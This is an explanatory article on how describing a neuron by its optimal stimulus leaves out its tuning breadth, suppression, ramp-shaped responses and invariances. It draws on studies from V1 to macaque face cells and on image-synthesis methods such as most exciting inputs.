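# What a neuron's optimal stimulus leaves out about its tuning and its role in coding

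## What is a neuron's optimal stimulus, and how is it found?

A sensory neuron is a nerve cell whose activity depends on something in the animal's surroundings or body, such as light falling on the eye or pressure on the skin. Neuroscientists often describe such a cell by its optimal stimulus, also called its preferred stimulus, which is the one that evokes the strongest response among all those they have tried. This is why people speak of a neuron for vertical edges or a neuron for faces. Researchers who study artificial neural networks describe single units in the same way, by the picture or passage of text that activates the unit most.

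Labeling a neuron by its optimal stimulus makes thousands of cells easy to compare, but it leaves out most of what a full account would contain, including how fast the response drops as the stimulus changes and which stimuli silence the cell. Some of these omissions matter for understanding how neurons carry information, because a neuron often distinguishes stimuli best where it is firing well below its maximum. Orientation-tuned neurons in primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes, can illustrate the basic concepts needed to explain why.

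### Response, baseline, noise and tuning

Neurons in V1 signal with spikes, brief electrical impulses of nearly constant size. Because the size hardly varies, physiologists usually measure a neuron's response as the number of spikes it fires in some window of time, or as its rate per second. Only light in a small patch of the visual field, called the neuron's receptive field, affects the count.

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (striate cortex is another name for V1), described a neuron that responded strongly to a narrow vertical slit of light, 1° wide and 8° long, over the middle of its receptive field. A horizontal slit in the same place had no effect. As they turned the slit towards the vertical, responses appeared and rose quickly to a maximum. They explained this by the layout of the field: light on a central strip excited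 the cell, and light on the areas to either side inhibited it. A vertical slit covered only the central strip. A large round spot covered the side areas as well and evoked no response.

Plotting the neuron's mean response against the slit's orientation gives its tuning curve. For a neuron like this one, the curve is a hump, with its peak at the optimal orientation and slopes on either side called the flanks. A tuning curve describes only part of the neuron's behaviour, because the experimenter varies the slit's orientation while holding its width, brightness and position fixed.

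The curve plots a mean because the same stimulus rarely evokes the same number of spikes each time it is shown, a variation called noise. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, describe V1 noise as Poisson, which means that the variance of the spike count equals its mean. Stronger responses therefore vary more in absolute terms but less relative to their mean. A stimulus that evokes 40 spikes on average gives counts with a standard deviation of a little over 6, about 16 per cent of the mean. At an average of 4 spikes, the standard deviation is 2, or half the mean.

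Most neurons fire even when there is nothing to look at. Their firing rate in the absence of any pattern is the baseline. Hubel and Wiesel called it maintained activity, and in their anaesthetised cats it lay between about 0.1 and 10 impulses per second. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, measured it in macaque monkeys as the mean response during the 300 milliseconds before the images appeared, while the animals looked at a plain grey screen. A stimulus can lower the rate below baseline as well as raise it. This reduction is called suppression, and a neuron whose baseline is close to zero can't drop far enough to show it. In many of Hubel and Wiesel's cells, the maintained activity was too slow or irregular for inhibition to show while the light was on, so they had to raise the firing rate with light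 on an excitatory region to see it fall.

### How the peak came to stand for the neuron

Neuroscientists have interpreted firing rates since 1926, when Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman recorded from a single stretch receptor in a frog's muscle. They found that the nerve fibre carried impulses of fixed size whose rate varied with the strength of the stimulus (Bewick and Banks, 2014, *Mechanotransduction in the muscle spindle*). For a stretch receptor, this is a graded code with no special stimulus. But the result led researchers to measure firing rates, and made it natural to interpret a high rate as a sign that a lot of something was present.

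In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) made the question of what a neuron responds to much richer. They recorded from fibres in the frog's optic nerve, which are the axons of the retina's ganglion cells, while moving small objects in front of the animal with magnets. They described their method as looking first for the kind of stimulus that caused the largest activity in a fibre, then for the aspect of that stimulus that excited the fibre, meaning that varying everything else changed the response little.

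The net convexity detectors, one of the four fibre types Lettvin and colleagues described, show how much the second step added. The group got the largest response by moving a dark object about half as wide as the receptive field across it. They then waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers through the field and got no response. A fly-sized object moving over the photograph produced an excellent response, but the same object fixed to the photograph and moved with it produced none. Naming the best stimulus would leave out most of this. The group nevertheless admitted they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", in a passage that Active Archives' *A system for detecting an accessible bug* reproduces.

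Colleagues were wary at first. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969), Barlow recalled hearing of the claims from Keffer Hartline, who had also recorded from frog ganglion cells, and thought that neither of them had initially believed much of it. In 1964, Barlow and two co-workers had written that they largely agreed with Lettvin's ideas but "do not feel happy with the names they give their units", a line quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014).

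Barlow gave the tradition its most explicit doctrine in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), which proposed five "dogmas" linking single neurons to perception as a possible neuron doctrine for psychology. One holds that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Another holds that a high impulse frequency in a neuron means high certainty that its trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire, is present. If so, knowing a neuron's trigger feature is nearly the same as knowing its function. *The Feature Detector* (Mollon, 1977) reviewed two decades in which physiologists had found neurons "apparently designed to detect" features of biological importance to the animal.

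Researchers still describe neurons by their optimal stimulus, even though the doctrine behind this habit has lost support. Butts and Goldman note that researchers typically label patches of visual cortex by the orientation that evokes the most activity there. They grant that this choice is intuitively appealing, because high firing rates are the easiest to distinguish from background firing. Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, attribute part of the habit to the phrase "preferred stimulus", which associates a neuron with its peak whether or not the speaker has a theory about what the neuron contributes.

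### Searching for the optimum

Hubel and Wiesel searched by hand, changing the size, shape and angle of a patch of light until the cell fired briskly. They studied 45 cells thoroughly, spending between two and nine hours on each. The stimulus they found depended on which patches they thought to try. Newer methods search a far larger space of stimuli, but every later method has the same limitation in some form, since a stimulus is always optimal within a particular set or space.

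Most of the search for a neuron's optimal stimulus no longer involves the animal. Researchers record the neuron's responses to several thousand images and train an artificial neural network to predict those responses from the images. The trained network is a digital twin of the neuron. Karantzas and colleagues used recordings from monkeys that kept their gaze still while viewing 15 images per 2.1-second trial and 7,500 to 15,000 different images per session. Their twins have two parts. The first is a bank of image filters shared by all the neurons and taken from a network already trained to classify photographs. The second is a separate readout for each neuron that converts the filters' output into a predicted response.

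A neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, and no model can predict that variation. Karantzas and colleagues therefore compared the twin's predictions with each neuron's average response over repeated showings of images left out of training, and kept only neurons for which the correlation exceeded 0.4. In V1, 443 of 453 neurons passed. In V4, a later visual area where neurons respond to more complex patterns, 205 of 394 did. The method therefore gives no optimal stimulus for almost half the V4 sample, and for the rest the optimum is only as good as the twin.

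The simplest way to search with a twin is to rank a large collection of images. Karantzas and colleagues had their twins predict each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a public image collection, and sorted the photographs from weakest to strongest predicted response. At the pace of the original sessions, a monkey would have needed nearly two days of continuous viewing to see each photograph once. The top-ranked images are real photographs, which is an advantage if one cares about what the animal might encounter. But the best photograph in the collection may drive the neuron much less than the best possible image would, and it will contain plenty of detail that has nothing to do with the response.

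The other approach builds an image from scratch. Its product is the most exciting input, or MEI, and the procedure is gradient ascent:

1. Start from an image of random noise, x₀, and have the twin predict the response r(x₀).
2. Compute the gradient of the response with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel, how much the predicted response would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The twin consists entirely of differentiable operations, so a computer can do this exactly.
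3. Nudge all the pixels in the direction that raises the response: xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + λ∇r(xᵢ), where λ sets the size of the step.
4. Rescale the image to a fixed norm b, replacing x with b·x/‖x‖. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. With mid-grey as zero, fixing it limits the image's overall contrast.
5. Clip any pixel that has left the permitted range of brightness, then return to step 2 until the predicted response stops improving.

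*A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* (2024) applied this method to models of retinal ganglion cells, using short film clips instead of still images. The search used a step size of 10 and a norm of 30, and ran for between 100 and 1,000 rounds.

Without the fixed contrast budget in step 4, the procedure would often fail to produce anything interesting. Many visual neurons respond more strongly as contrast rises, so the ascent could keep improving the score simply by making light parts lighter and dark parts darker. Under a fixed budget, it has to put contrast where it raises the score most. The optimum therefore depends on the budget, which is an imperfect control. Karantzas and colleagues, who also gave all their images the same norm within the receptive field, caution that this equates overall contrast without fully equating the contrast that is effective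 for a given cell.

Gradient ascent can also stop at a local high point, where every small change lowers the predicted response although a better image exists elsewhere, so researchers usually repeat the search from different noise. The image may also exploit some quirk of the twin. Karantzas and colleagues tested for this by passing their MEIs to separately trained models, which consistently ranked them in the top percentiles of a reference set of 200,000 natural images. Earlier experiments, which they cite, had confirmed that MEIs drive real neurons strongly. Gradient descent gives the least exciting input instead. The search can also work without a twin. In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021), the recorded site's own live responses steered an image generator.

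The same technique works on artificial units, where it is usually called feature visualization. It needs no twin there, because the search can run on the network itself. The method came to neuroscience from work on artificial networks, as *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses* (2025), a study of the auditory system, acknowledges. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) uses a common variant, which maximizes the predicted response plus a term that keeps the search among images of a suitable kind.

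### One optimum, many neurons

All these searches look for the same mathematical object. Write f(x) for the neuron's mean response to stimulus x. The optimal stimulus is

x* = arg max f(x),

that is, the x at which f is largest, within whatever set and contrast budget the search allows. Finding x* and its rate f(x*) fixes a single point of f, together with the fact that no other point is higher.

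Knowing a neuron's optimal stimulus x* and its peak rate constrains its response function f very little. If h is any function that is zero at x* and never negative, then f − h has the same optimum and peak rate as f. Firing rates cannot be negative, so h must not exceed f, but infinitely many choices of h remain. Some remove nearly all the response to everything except x*, while others slightly reduce the response to some stimuli.

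Three invented V1 neurons show what this freedom allows. All have a baseline of 10 spikes per second and a peak of 40, at vertical. For the first two the response follows the bell-shaped curve that Yarrow and Seriès use for peaked tuning,

f(θ) = 10 + 30·exp(−θ²/2ω²),

where θ is the tilt away from vertical, between 0° and 90°, and ω sets the breadth. The narrow neuron has ω = 10° and the broad one ω = 30°. The third neuron is the broad one minus 9·sin⁴θ, a term that is zero at vertical and reaches 9 spikes per second at horizontal. The table gives their mean rates, in spikes per second, for five gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) at different tilts.

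| Neuron | 0° (vertical) | 15° | 30° | 60° | 90° (horizontal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Broad | 40 | 36 | 28 | 14 | 10 |
| Broad, with suppression | 40 | 36 | 28 | 9 | 1 |

All three neurons have the same optimal stimulus, a vertical grating that evokes 40 spikes per second, so gradient ascent on any of their tuning curves ends at that grating. Ranking the gratings by response doesn't distinguish the neurons either if only the order is kept, because each neuron's response falls steadily with tilt, though the narrow neuron's last few decreases are far too small to measure.

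Firing rates distinguish the neurons only at the right stimuli. A 15° tilt halves the narrow neuron's rate but lowers the other two neurons' rates by only about a tenth. This drop is small relative to the noise. If the counts are Poisson and each presentation lasts one second, the 15° grating will evoke more spikes from the broad neuron than the vertical grating does in roughly one comparison out of three, so an experimenter with few repeats could easily name the wrong optimum. The broad and suppressed neurons are practically indistinguishable until the grating is well past 30°. At horizontal, the broad neuron fires at its baseline rate and the suppressed neuron has almost stopped firing, but an experimenter who tested only gratings near the optimum would have no reason to suspect a difference.

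## How does the response fall away from the optimum?

The three invented neurons differ in how quickly their firing drops as the grating tilts, a property physiologists call tuning breadth. One common measure is the half-width at half height, which is how far the stimulus must move from the optimum before the response falls halfway from its peak to the baseline. Bandwidth usually means the full distance between the half-height points on the two flanks.

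Each neuron's response is halfway down from its peak when exp(−θ²/2ω²) equals ½, which happens at θ = ω√(2 ln 2), or about 1.18ω. The narrow neuron (ω = 10°) therefore has a half-width of 12°, and the broad one (ω = 30°) has a half-width of 35°.

These numbers depend on whether the curve's height is measured from the baseline or from zero. Measured from zero, half the peak is 20 spikes per second, and the same two neurons have half-widths of 15° and 44°. A half-width also describes only the upper part of the curve. The broad neuron with suppression has a half-width of 34°, almost the same as the plain broad neuron's, so the half-width does not reveal the suppression.

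### One neuron, many breadths

The optimal stimulus alone doesn't show how broad a neuron's tuning is, because the slope at the peak of a smooth tuning curve is zero whether the curve is broad or narrow. Breadth affects the curvature, which for a bell-shaped curve is −A/ω² at the peak, where A is the height above baseline and ω is the width. The curvature is −0.3 spikes per second per square degree for the narrow neuron and about −0.03 for the broad one, a ninefold difference. Measuring breadth requires moving the stimulus away from the optimum and recording the response again, which is easy with a digital twin.

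A neuron's optimum can help predict its tuning breadth if the two are correlated across a population. *The Emergence of Tuning to Global Shape Properties of Radial Frequency Patterns* used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity, while people viewed closed shapes whose outlines undulate a set number of times. The study separately estimated the preferred frequency and tuning breadth of each voxel, a small block of tissue containing many neurons. The voxels fell into two clusters, one narrowly tuned to low frequencies and the other broadly tuned to higher ones. Knowing this pattern, one could guess a voxel's breadth from its preferred frequency, but finding the pattern required measuring both.

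Breadth also depends on which property of the stimulus changes. Imagine a V1 neuron for which a 15° tilt halves the response, while changing the stripes from red to green barely affects it. This neuron is narrow for orientation and broad for colour, and its optimal stimulus, say a vertical red grating, gives no sign that the redness hardly matters. In general, if x* is the optimum and v is any direction in which one can change the image, then for small steps α

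f(x* + αv) ≈ f(x*) − ½k(v)α²,

where k(v) is how sharply the response curves downwards along v. There is a separate k for every direction.

Comparing tuning breadth across stimulus dimensions requires a common scale, because orientation is measured in degrees and spatial frequency (the fineness of a pattern) in octaves, or doublings. Breadth can also describe either a single neuron or a whole region. *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* defined a band as the range of spatial frequencies for which the fMRI response exceeds a criterion. The band was about two octaves wide in V1, a fourfold range, and about five octaves wide in ventral temporal cortex, a thirty-twofold range. A region can respond to a wide range because its neurons are broadly tuned or because it contains narrowly tuned neurons with different preferences, and these possibilities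 are hard to distinguish with fMRI. The distinction matters because the breadth of single neurons affects how precisely a population can encode a stimulus.

### Bells and ramps

Measuring half-width assumes that the tuning curve has a peak with a flank on each side, as many do. In V4, Pasupathy and Connor (2001) found cells that responded to particular pieces of an outline, such as a convex angle next to a concave curve. Gaussian (bell-shaped) functions of the contour's curvature and position fitted the responses much better than functions of edge orientation did.

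Face cells, which respond much more to faces than to other objects, often respond most strongly to an extreme value of a facial feature. Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, recorded from the middle face patch, a region made up almost entirely of face cells. They used cartoon faces with 19 features, such as the distance between the eyes, that all varied at random at the same time, each from −5 to +5. A cell's tuning curve for one feature was its average response to all the faces with a given value of that feature, whatever their other features, according to *A mixture of sparse coding models explaining properties of face neurons*. The most common shape was a ramp, with the response rising from one end of the range to the other.

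A ramp has no half-width in the usual sense, and its "optimum" is only the edge of the range searched. Suppose a cell's rate is 20 + 3u + 0.5v spikes per second, where u is the distance between the eyes and v is the width of the mouth, both on the cartoon scale. If each feature can range from −5 to +5, the best face is at u = 5, v = 5 and evokes 37.5 spikes per second. If the range is −10 to +10, the best face is at u = 10, v = 10 and evokes 55.

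The optimum depends on the shape of the tested range as well as its size. If u and v together must lie within a circle of radius 5, like the fixed contrast budget in an MEI search, the best face has u = 4.9 and v = 0.8. The square range gave the mouth its most extreme value, even though the mouth affects the cell only one-sixth as much as the eyes do. A researcher looking at that picture would have taken the wide mouth for an important part of the cell's preference. A firing rate can't rise forever, so every ramp must level off or turn down somewhere, but a measurement that stops before that point can't show where.

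### Mapping the hill around an evolved image

Ramps may be the sides of hills whose peaks lie far from the images tested. Two studies by Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce bear on this explanation. Both used image generators, networks that turn a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Small changes to the code make small changes to the picture, so an experimenter can start from one image, change its code gradually in any direction, and record how the neuron's response changes.

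*Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) treats the classic tuning curve as a slice through a landscape with many dimensions. The ventral stream runs from V1 through V4 to inferotemporal cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects and complex parts. Wang and Ponce used each neuron's firing to guide an image generator towards a prototype, an image that drove the neuron strongly, and then mapped the responses around it. The landscapes were smooth and bell-shaped, consistent with radial basis functions, whose value depends only on the distance from a centre. They concluded that visual neurons are better viewed as signalling distances to prototypes. This view restores much of the importance of the optimal stimulus, since a prototype and a tuning breadth would describe most of what the neuron does. But they mapped the landscapes only around peaks, where responses fall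 almost by definition.

The later study included searches that failed. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, recorded from macaques through electrodes in V1, V4 and posterior inferotemporal cortex. In each session they chose one recording site and showed the monkey pictures from BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet photographs, for 100 milliseconds each. They scored each picture by the site's mean firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared. An evolutionary algorithm used the scores and the pictures' input codes to propose new codes, and repeated this for 10 to 60 rounds until the responses stopped improving.

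They then averaged the codes of the last generation and used the resulting image as the centre of their map. BigGAN's code has 128 numbers that determine what kind of object appears and 128 that determine things like its pose and size. From each half they took ten directions, at right angles to one another and ordered by how much the picture changes along them. Equal steps in the code do not change the picture equally, so they adjusted the steps to match on a measure of perceptual difference, which gives every axis the common scale that degrees and octaves lack. They used nine images per axis, the centre and four on either side, out to a perceptual distance of 0.40. The monkey saw each image five to seven times.

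| | After successful evolution | After unsuccessful evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Axes tested | 660 | 436 |
| Axes along which firing changed significantly | 342 (52%) | 103 (24%) |
| Of these, bell-shaped | 178 (52%) | 26 (25%) |
| Of these, ramp-shaped | 41 (12%) | 37 (36%) |
| Of these, neither | 123 (36%) | 40 (39%) |

When the evolution had strongly raised the firing rate, the peaks of the curves lay nearer the centre, at an average distance of 0.18, compared with 0.25 when it had not. Wang and Ponce take this to show that one neuron's tuning can look bell-shaped or ramp-shaped depending on how far the test images are from its peak.

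The pattern fits that reading, though the bell category was loosely defined. It included any curve with a single peak that was not at ±0.40, even one that peaked at 0.32 and so had a long slope on one side and a very short one on the other. More than a third of the tuned curves fitted neither description. The most useful number for judging tuning breadth may be 318, the count of axes on which firing did not change significantly even though the evolution had succeeded. On some of these axes, firing probably changed too little to detect in five to seven showings. On others, the neuron is presumably very broadly tuned, although the pictures changed as much along those axes as along the rest.

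An evolution can also fail because the search cannot reach the stimuli that drive a neuron well, not only because it stopped partway up a hill. Before drawing the axes, Wang and Ponce ran paired searches with BigGAN, which generates objects, and DeePSim, which generates texture-like patterns. At ten V1 sites, all ten DeePSim searches succeeded and all ten BigGAN searches failed, so the neurons had effective stimuli that the object search could not reach. The two groups in the table also come from different sessions, many of them at sites where the electrode picked up several neurons at once, and nobody followed a single cell from a ramp up to its peak.

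### Faces along a single axis

The best-known case for ramps comes from Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*. They built a face space that describes each face with 50 numbers, starting from 200 frontal photographs with 58 landmarks marked on each, such as points along the outline and the mouth. The positions of the landmarks gave the shape of each face. They then warped every photograph until its landmarks matched the average positions, and the differences that remained were differences in appearance. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of examples varies most, reduced shape and appearance to 25 numbers each. The average face sits at the origin of this space.

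Chang and Tsao drew 2,000 faces at random from this space and showed each one three to five times to two macaques while recording from 205 face cells. About half the cells were in middle face patches and the rest in AM, an anterior patch that seems to be the last stage of face processing in inferotemporal cortex. For each cell they calculated the spike-triggered average, the average of all the faces weighted by how many spikes each one evoked. This average defines the cell's preferred axis, a direction in the space. When they grouped the faces by position along that axis, the response rose as a ramp from its lowest value at one extreme to its highest at the other. On average a cell showed significant tuning to about six of the 50 dimensions. Middle-patch cells tended to be tuned more to shape, and AM cells more to appearance.

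If responses are ramps, a weighted sum of a face's features should predict them, and it should also be possible to recover the features from the responses. Chang and Tsao fitted a linear model to the population's responses to 1,999 faces and used it to reconstruct the remaining one. When they compared the reconstruction with 40 faces from the set, the correct face was the closest match about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent by chance.

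*Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes the axis code as

r = c·f + c₀,

where r is the cell's response, f is the list of face features, c is the preferred axis and c₀ is a constant. The dot product multiplies each feature by the cell's weight for it and adds up the results, so the response depends only on how far the face lies along c. Adding any change g that is at right angles to c gives c·(f + g) = c·f, because c·g = 0, and the rate stays the same. A 50-dimensional space has 49 independent directions of this kind, which make up the cell's null space. Chang and Tsao measured the responses along such directions and found them flat. They also built pairs of faces that looked drastically different and evoked identical responses in a single cell.

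The null space is nearly the whole face space. If the features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, two random faces typically lie √100 = 10 units apart. Two random faces at the same point on a cell's axis, which therefore evoke the same rate, typically lie √98 ≈ 9.9 units apart. Equal responses from a cell are thus almost no evidence that two faces look alike. An image of the cell's favourite face, which is the average face exaggerated along c as far as the range allows, can't show this.

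### An axis, or a particular face?

The older account is that face cells are tuned to individual faces. In the exemplar-based model described by Cao (2025), highly selective neurons represent faces and keep their preferences when a face's appearance changes in other respects. The AM patch seemed to contain such neurons, since some cells there respond to only a few individuals, whichever way the head is turned. Earlier fMRI work in people, described in *Perceptual shape sensitivity to upright and inverted faces*, supports this account indirectly. It measured adaptation, the weakening of a response when a stimulus repeats. Adaptation to morphed faces suggested tuning narrower than a single face, and it matched how well the subjects could tell the faces apart. Because fMRI pools signals across neurons, applying this result to single neurons requires assumptions about how adaptation works.

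A cell that responds to only a few people need not be tuned to any of them. Chang and Tsao found that real faces had a roughly Gaussian distribution along each axis of their face space, so few faces lie far out along any one axis. A cell that follows the axis code but fires only for faces more than two standard deviations out would respond to about 2 per cent of faces, and it would seem to be tuned to those particular people. Chang and Tsao report that even the sparse AM cells had flat responses across the null space, the directions perpendicular to a cell's preferred axis.

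The ramp itself does little to decide between the accounts, because an exemplar cell can produce one as well. Suppose a cell's response is A·exp(−|f − e|²/2s²), a bump centred on a particular face e, with breadth s. Let E be the distance of e from the average face. Take any face and call its position along the line towards e a, and its distance from that line d. The response is then

A·exp(−(a − E)²/2s²)·exp(−d²/2s²).

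As long as few of the test faces lie beyond E, the part containing a rises like a ramp. Wang and Ponce describe the same effect for images far from a peak. The part containing d makes the response fall as the face moves sideways. E does not appear in this part, so moving the peak further away does not flatten the sideways curves, which only a larger s can do.

If the response falls by less than a tenth over two standard deviations of movement at right angles to the ramp, the bump's width s must be at least 4.4 standard deviations. If the response also triples between −2 and +2 standard deviations along the ramp, the bump's centre must be at least 5 standard deviations out along that single axis, where practically no real faces lie. Describing the cell as tuned to the face at the centre would be misleading, even though that face is mathematically its optimum. The axis code is in effect a very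 broad bump with a distant centre.

The 2026 mapping data only partly reconcile the two accounts. They make it plausible that many ramps are the sides of bell-shaped tuning curves with distant peaks, but they don't explain the null space, where the response stays flat. A tuning curve that is a bell in one set of coordinates can also be a ramp in another. BigGAN turns codes into images in a highly nonlinear way, so a cell whose response is linear in facial features might well rise and then fall along a straight line through BigGAN's code space.

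The 2022 maps raise a similar problem. Wang (2023), in *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*, fitted tuning maps with a Kent function, a bell-shaped surface defined on a sphere. Even a perfectly linear cell has a peak on a sphere, because its response varies as the cosine of the angle from its preferred direction, falling halfway to c₀ at 60°. A bell-shaped map is therefore evidence against a linear code only if it is clearly narrower than this cosine curve. Susilo (2010), studying how people perceive faces, had already concluded that face space appears to use both linear and nonlinear representations.

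Newer recordings suggest that a cell's preferred axis can change. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects and calculated two preferred axes for each face cell, one from its responses to faces and one from its responses to objects. The two axes were uncorrelated, whereas they would agree if the cell had a single axis for everything. A cell's face axis explained none of the variation in its responses to objects.

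The explanation was timing. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, the face and object axes were aligned, and both pointed towards the region of the space where faces lie. Then, in 62 per cent of cells in the middle lateral patch, the face axis reversed along the two main dimensions while the object axis stayed where it was. Shi and colleagues interpret the reversal as a switch from detecting faces to telling them apart.

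After the switch, a cell that has reversed prefers the more face-like objects and, among faces, those closer to the objects. These two opposing ramps, averaged over time, would resemble a hill with its top between the two groups, even though the cell follows a ramp within each group. The optimal face would also depend on when one counted the spikes. A search that scored images by firing between 50 and 200 milliseconds, the window Wang and Ponce used, would combine spikes from before and after the reversal.

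## Which other stimuli drive the neuron just as well?

Chang and Tsao's pairs of dissimilar faces that evoked identical responses are an example of invariance, a change in the stimulus that leaves a unit's response nearly unchanged. If f(x) is again the neuron's mean response to stimulus x, the stimuli that evoke a given rate c form a level set, {x : f(x) = c}, which is like a contour line on a map. An invariance moves the stimulus along this set. For a face cell that follows the axis code, each level set is a flat sheet perpendicular to the preferred axis.

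*On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022) proposes that if a neuron is tuned to d stimulus dimensions, the stimuli that evoke the same firing rate near a local maximum form a sphere-like level set of d − 1 dimensions around it. If d is 2, the level set is a ring. For example, if a neuron is tuned to the tilt and stripe width of a grating, a grating with the right tilt and a slightly wrong stripe width can evoke the same rate as one with the right stripe width and a slightly wrong tilt.

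Every neuron with a peak has rings like this, so finding them reveals little about a particular neuron. A more useful measure is how far the stimulus can change while the response stays close to its maximum. If "close" means at least 85 per cent of the peak rate, the stimulus can tilt by about 7° for the narrow invented neuron from earlier and about 20° for the broad one. An image with thousands of pixels can change in thousands of directions. Along some of them the response may hardly fall, which would make the peak one point on a long ridge of nearly equal responses.

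### The phase of a grating

Complex cells in V1 are a well-known example of neurons with a ridge of equally effective stimuli. The phase of a grating is the position of its stripes, so a shift of half a cycle puts black stripes where the white ones were. A simple cell compares the image with one filter, usually a Gabor patch, a small set of stripes that fades out towards its edges. Shifting the best grating by a quarter of a cycle abolishes the simple cell's response. A complex cell also prefers one orientation and one stripe width, but it responds to every phase.

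The standard description of a complex cell, the energy model, uses two Gabor filters a quarter of a cycle apart, g₀ and g₉₀, and adds their squared outputs:

r = (g₀·x)² + (g₉₀·x)².

For a grating of phase φ, one filter's output is proportional to cos φ and the other's to sin φ. Since cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, the response is the same at every phase.

Any single image of a complex cell's optimal stimulus must have some phase, and the image doesn't show that this phase is arbitrary. Gradient ascent therefore produces the same kind of picture, a single Gabor patch, for simple and complex cells. A spike-triggered average, the method Chang and Tsao used on face cells, would be blank for a perfect complex cell if the test images included each grating and its half-cycle shift equally often, because the two average to uniform grey.

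Repeating the search from different random noise would reveal a perfect invariance to phase, because each run would stop at a different phase. Real invariances are less exact. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell adds up the outputs of several simple cells with different preferred phases, and such a sum will vary slightly with phase. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, simulated a cell of this kind. Its response stayed above 80 per cent of the maximum at every phase, but four of six searches ended at the same image. The slight variation had determined the optimum, and the result did not show the cell's most important property, its tolerance to changes in phase.

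### Searching for a set of images

Cadena and colleagues solved this by synthesising several images at once. Their search starts from a batch of noise images x₁ to xₙ and uses gradient ascent to maximise

Σ f(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ·min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term rewards images that drive the unit. P(x) is the probability of the image according to a model of natural images, so the second term discourages unnatural patterns. The last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, which pushes the images apart.

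Using the smallest distance matters because the average distance can be large even when many images are duplicates. If a batch has three gratings with one phase and three with the opposite phase, the average separation over all pairs is 108°, the same as for six gratings spread evenly around the cycle. The smallest separation is 0° in the batch with duplicates and 60° in the evenly spread batch.

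The weight λ sets how strongly the search favours variety among the images over a high response. Cadena and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time, and for each unit kept the largest one at which the average response stayed above a threshold. The threshold was 80 per cent of the maximum for the simulated complex cell and 90 per cent for units in VGG-19, an artificial network trained to classify photographs. With λ chosen this way, the simulated cell's images spread evenly over all phases.

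In one layer of VGG-19, the search at least doubled the smallest distance between images for all 256 units, and increased it a hundredfold for some, while reducing the response by no more than a tenth. Units in an identical network with random weights were much less invariant, so the invariance came from training rather than the network's architecture. Units also differed in what they were invariant to. One responded to a dark grid regardless of the position or orientation of its lines. Another responded to circular shapes of various sizes and colours, but only in the lower half of its receptive field.

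Another way to look for invariances is to start at the peak and follow the directions in which the response curves least, those with the smallest k(v). For an energy-model cell whose optimum is a grating of phase 0, k is zero along g₉₀ if the contrast is fixed. But this flat direction describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the optimum. The equally good gratings form a ring, and a straight line from the optimum, rescaled to the same contrast at each step, approaches a quarter-cycle shift, so it never reaches a half-cycle shift. To go all the way round the ring, the search has to recalculate the flat direction as it moves.

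Both approaches use gradients, which can be computed for a digital twin but not for a living neuron. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) proposed a gradient-free search for invariances.

### Two-part receptive fields in mouse V1

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, applied the idea of diverse images to living neurons. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of V1 neurons by calcium imaging, which uses a fluorescent protein to track each cell's activity. Overnight they trained a digital twin and synthesised images for each neuron, and the next day they tested those images on the same neurons. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the twins' predictions had a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.71 with responses to photographs left out of training.

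For each neuron they synthesised the MEI and then 20 "varied exciting inputs", images that differed from one another as much as possible in their pixels but each had a predicted response of at least 85 per cent of the MEI's. They measured variety with a diversity index on which an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. The mouse neurons' scores were spread continuously between 0 and 1. Some neurons had 20 nearly identical images, like a simple cell, and a small subset had images that differed only in phase, like a complex cell.

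Many neurons fit neither classical type. In one part of the receptive field, all the images for a neuron showed the same coarse pattern in the same place. In the rest of the field, the images looked like pieces cut from different places in one larger sheet of finer texture. Moving the texture changed the response little, but replacing it with a different texture or changing the coarse pattern reduced the response.

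The twin had predicted that the 20 images would evoke 85 per cent of the MEI's response. In the living animals, they evoked 75 per cent on average, measured in 500 neurons from eight mice. They therefore drive the neuron almost as well as the MEI, but not equally well. The images were not just near-copies of the MEI. Ding and colleagues made control images by changing the MEI in random directions, keeping them closer to it, pixel for pixel, than any of the 20. These evoked only 55 per cent of the response to the 20 images, and natural image patches chosen for their closeness to the MEI evoked 63 per cent, so the direction of the change mattered more than its size.

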